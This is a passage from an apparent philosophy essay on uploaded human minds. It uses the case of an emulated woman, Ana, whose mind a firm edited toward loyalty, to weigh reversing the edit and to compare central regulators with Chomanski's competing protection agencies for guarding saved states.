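With an uploaded person, the regulator can often avoid the choice. The keeper can run Monday's Ana as a separate person and leave the loyal Ana alone. Monday's Ana gets her life back, as she asked, though six months late, and no engineer edits anyone. A court could order the firm to pay for both women's running time and forbid it to profit from the loyal Ana's work. The two women would have to divide their savings, and their friends would have to get used to having two Anas. The loyal Ana would still lack the independence the firm took from her,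 but she could ask for it back at any time.

The conflict returns if the hardware can run only one of them. Much then depends on how long ago the edit was, as with the restoration clause in Ana's contract. Within hours of the edit, the keeper has good reason to run Monday's Ana and store the loyal Ana, but after some years it would be wrong to stop the loyal Ana. No argument here gives an exact cutoff. The keeper should store whichever Ana he stops running, so that she can run again when there is hardware for her.

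The case for reversal is weaker if Ana consented to the edit, because nobody took anything from her. Suppose she approved edit C after the trial, and halfway through the reversal year the keeper wakes her saved state for a second review. The saved Ana now thinks the edit was a mistake, but the edited Ana wants to keep her loyalty. The saved Ana's veto could reasonably block further edits, but it shouldn't be enough to undo this one against the wishes of a competent woman whose loyalty began with her own consent.

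### Who should keep the saved states

A keeper who can wake an earlier Ana, show her evidence and perhaps restore her has much the same power over her as the firm. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protection services may be necessary, because owners could otherwise mistreat minds unseen.

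Chomanski doubts that a single authority would use such powers well, since imperfect people would run it too. Special interests could gain control of licences to create emulations. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protective services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect participants. Chomanski makes a similar objection to Sandberg's proposal that emulations should own the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption and tamper-resistant machines, because somebody would still have to enforce their ownership. Voters could in principle correct a bad regulator, but most know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

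His alternative is competition. Emulations who earn money could pay agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the service was poor. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for neglected emulations, since each one could become a customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments had to compete for their taxes. Ana could then divide her records between two keepers and replace either one if it became too friendly with the firm.

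Chomanski acknowledges that a laboratory might create emulations in secret, though he expects agencies to find ways of detecting this, perhaps by monitoring energy use. He also acknowledges that governments might compete to attract research by narrowing their definition of abuse, and he isn't sure how to prevent that. His evidence is lopsided, because he judges central authorities by their record but competing agencies by how their incentives ought to work, since no such agencies exist for emulations.

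Competition protects customers who want to leave a bad supplier, but edit C would remove Ana's wish to leave. Once loyal to the firm, Ana might cancel her independent keeper and choose one the firm recommends. Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves personal identity, people could arrange their protection before they are uploaded. That would help Ana if her contract also stopped an edited successor from dismissing the keeper at once. A waiting period and an outside review might be enough, without binding her forever.

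Someone must also make the firm release Ana's file when she decides to move. If the firm can refuse, ten competing agencies are no use to her. A court or regulator with power over the firm would have to enforce a right to leave, so competition depends on some central authority.

A saved state has no income and can't switch agencies while it isn't running, and a newly made trial copy may have no money. Chomanski considers a similar problem with emulated animals, which couldn't make contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could give someone a reason to watch over saved states and trial copies. Chomanski admits that it could also give litigants a reason to hope for abuse, and suggests that companies insuring the creators might help limit this. For a trial copy, the damages would have to include enough running time for her to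 live on, or the person who sued for her could win the case and leave her without a computer to run on.
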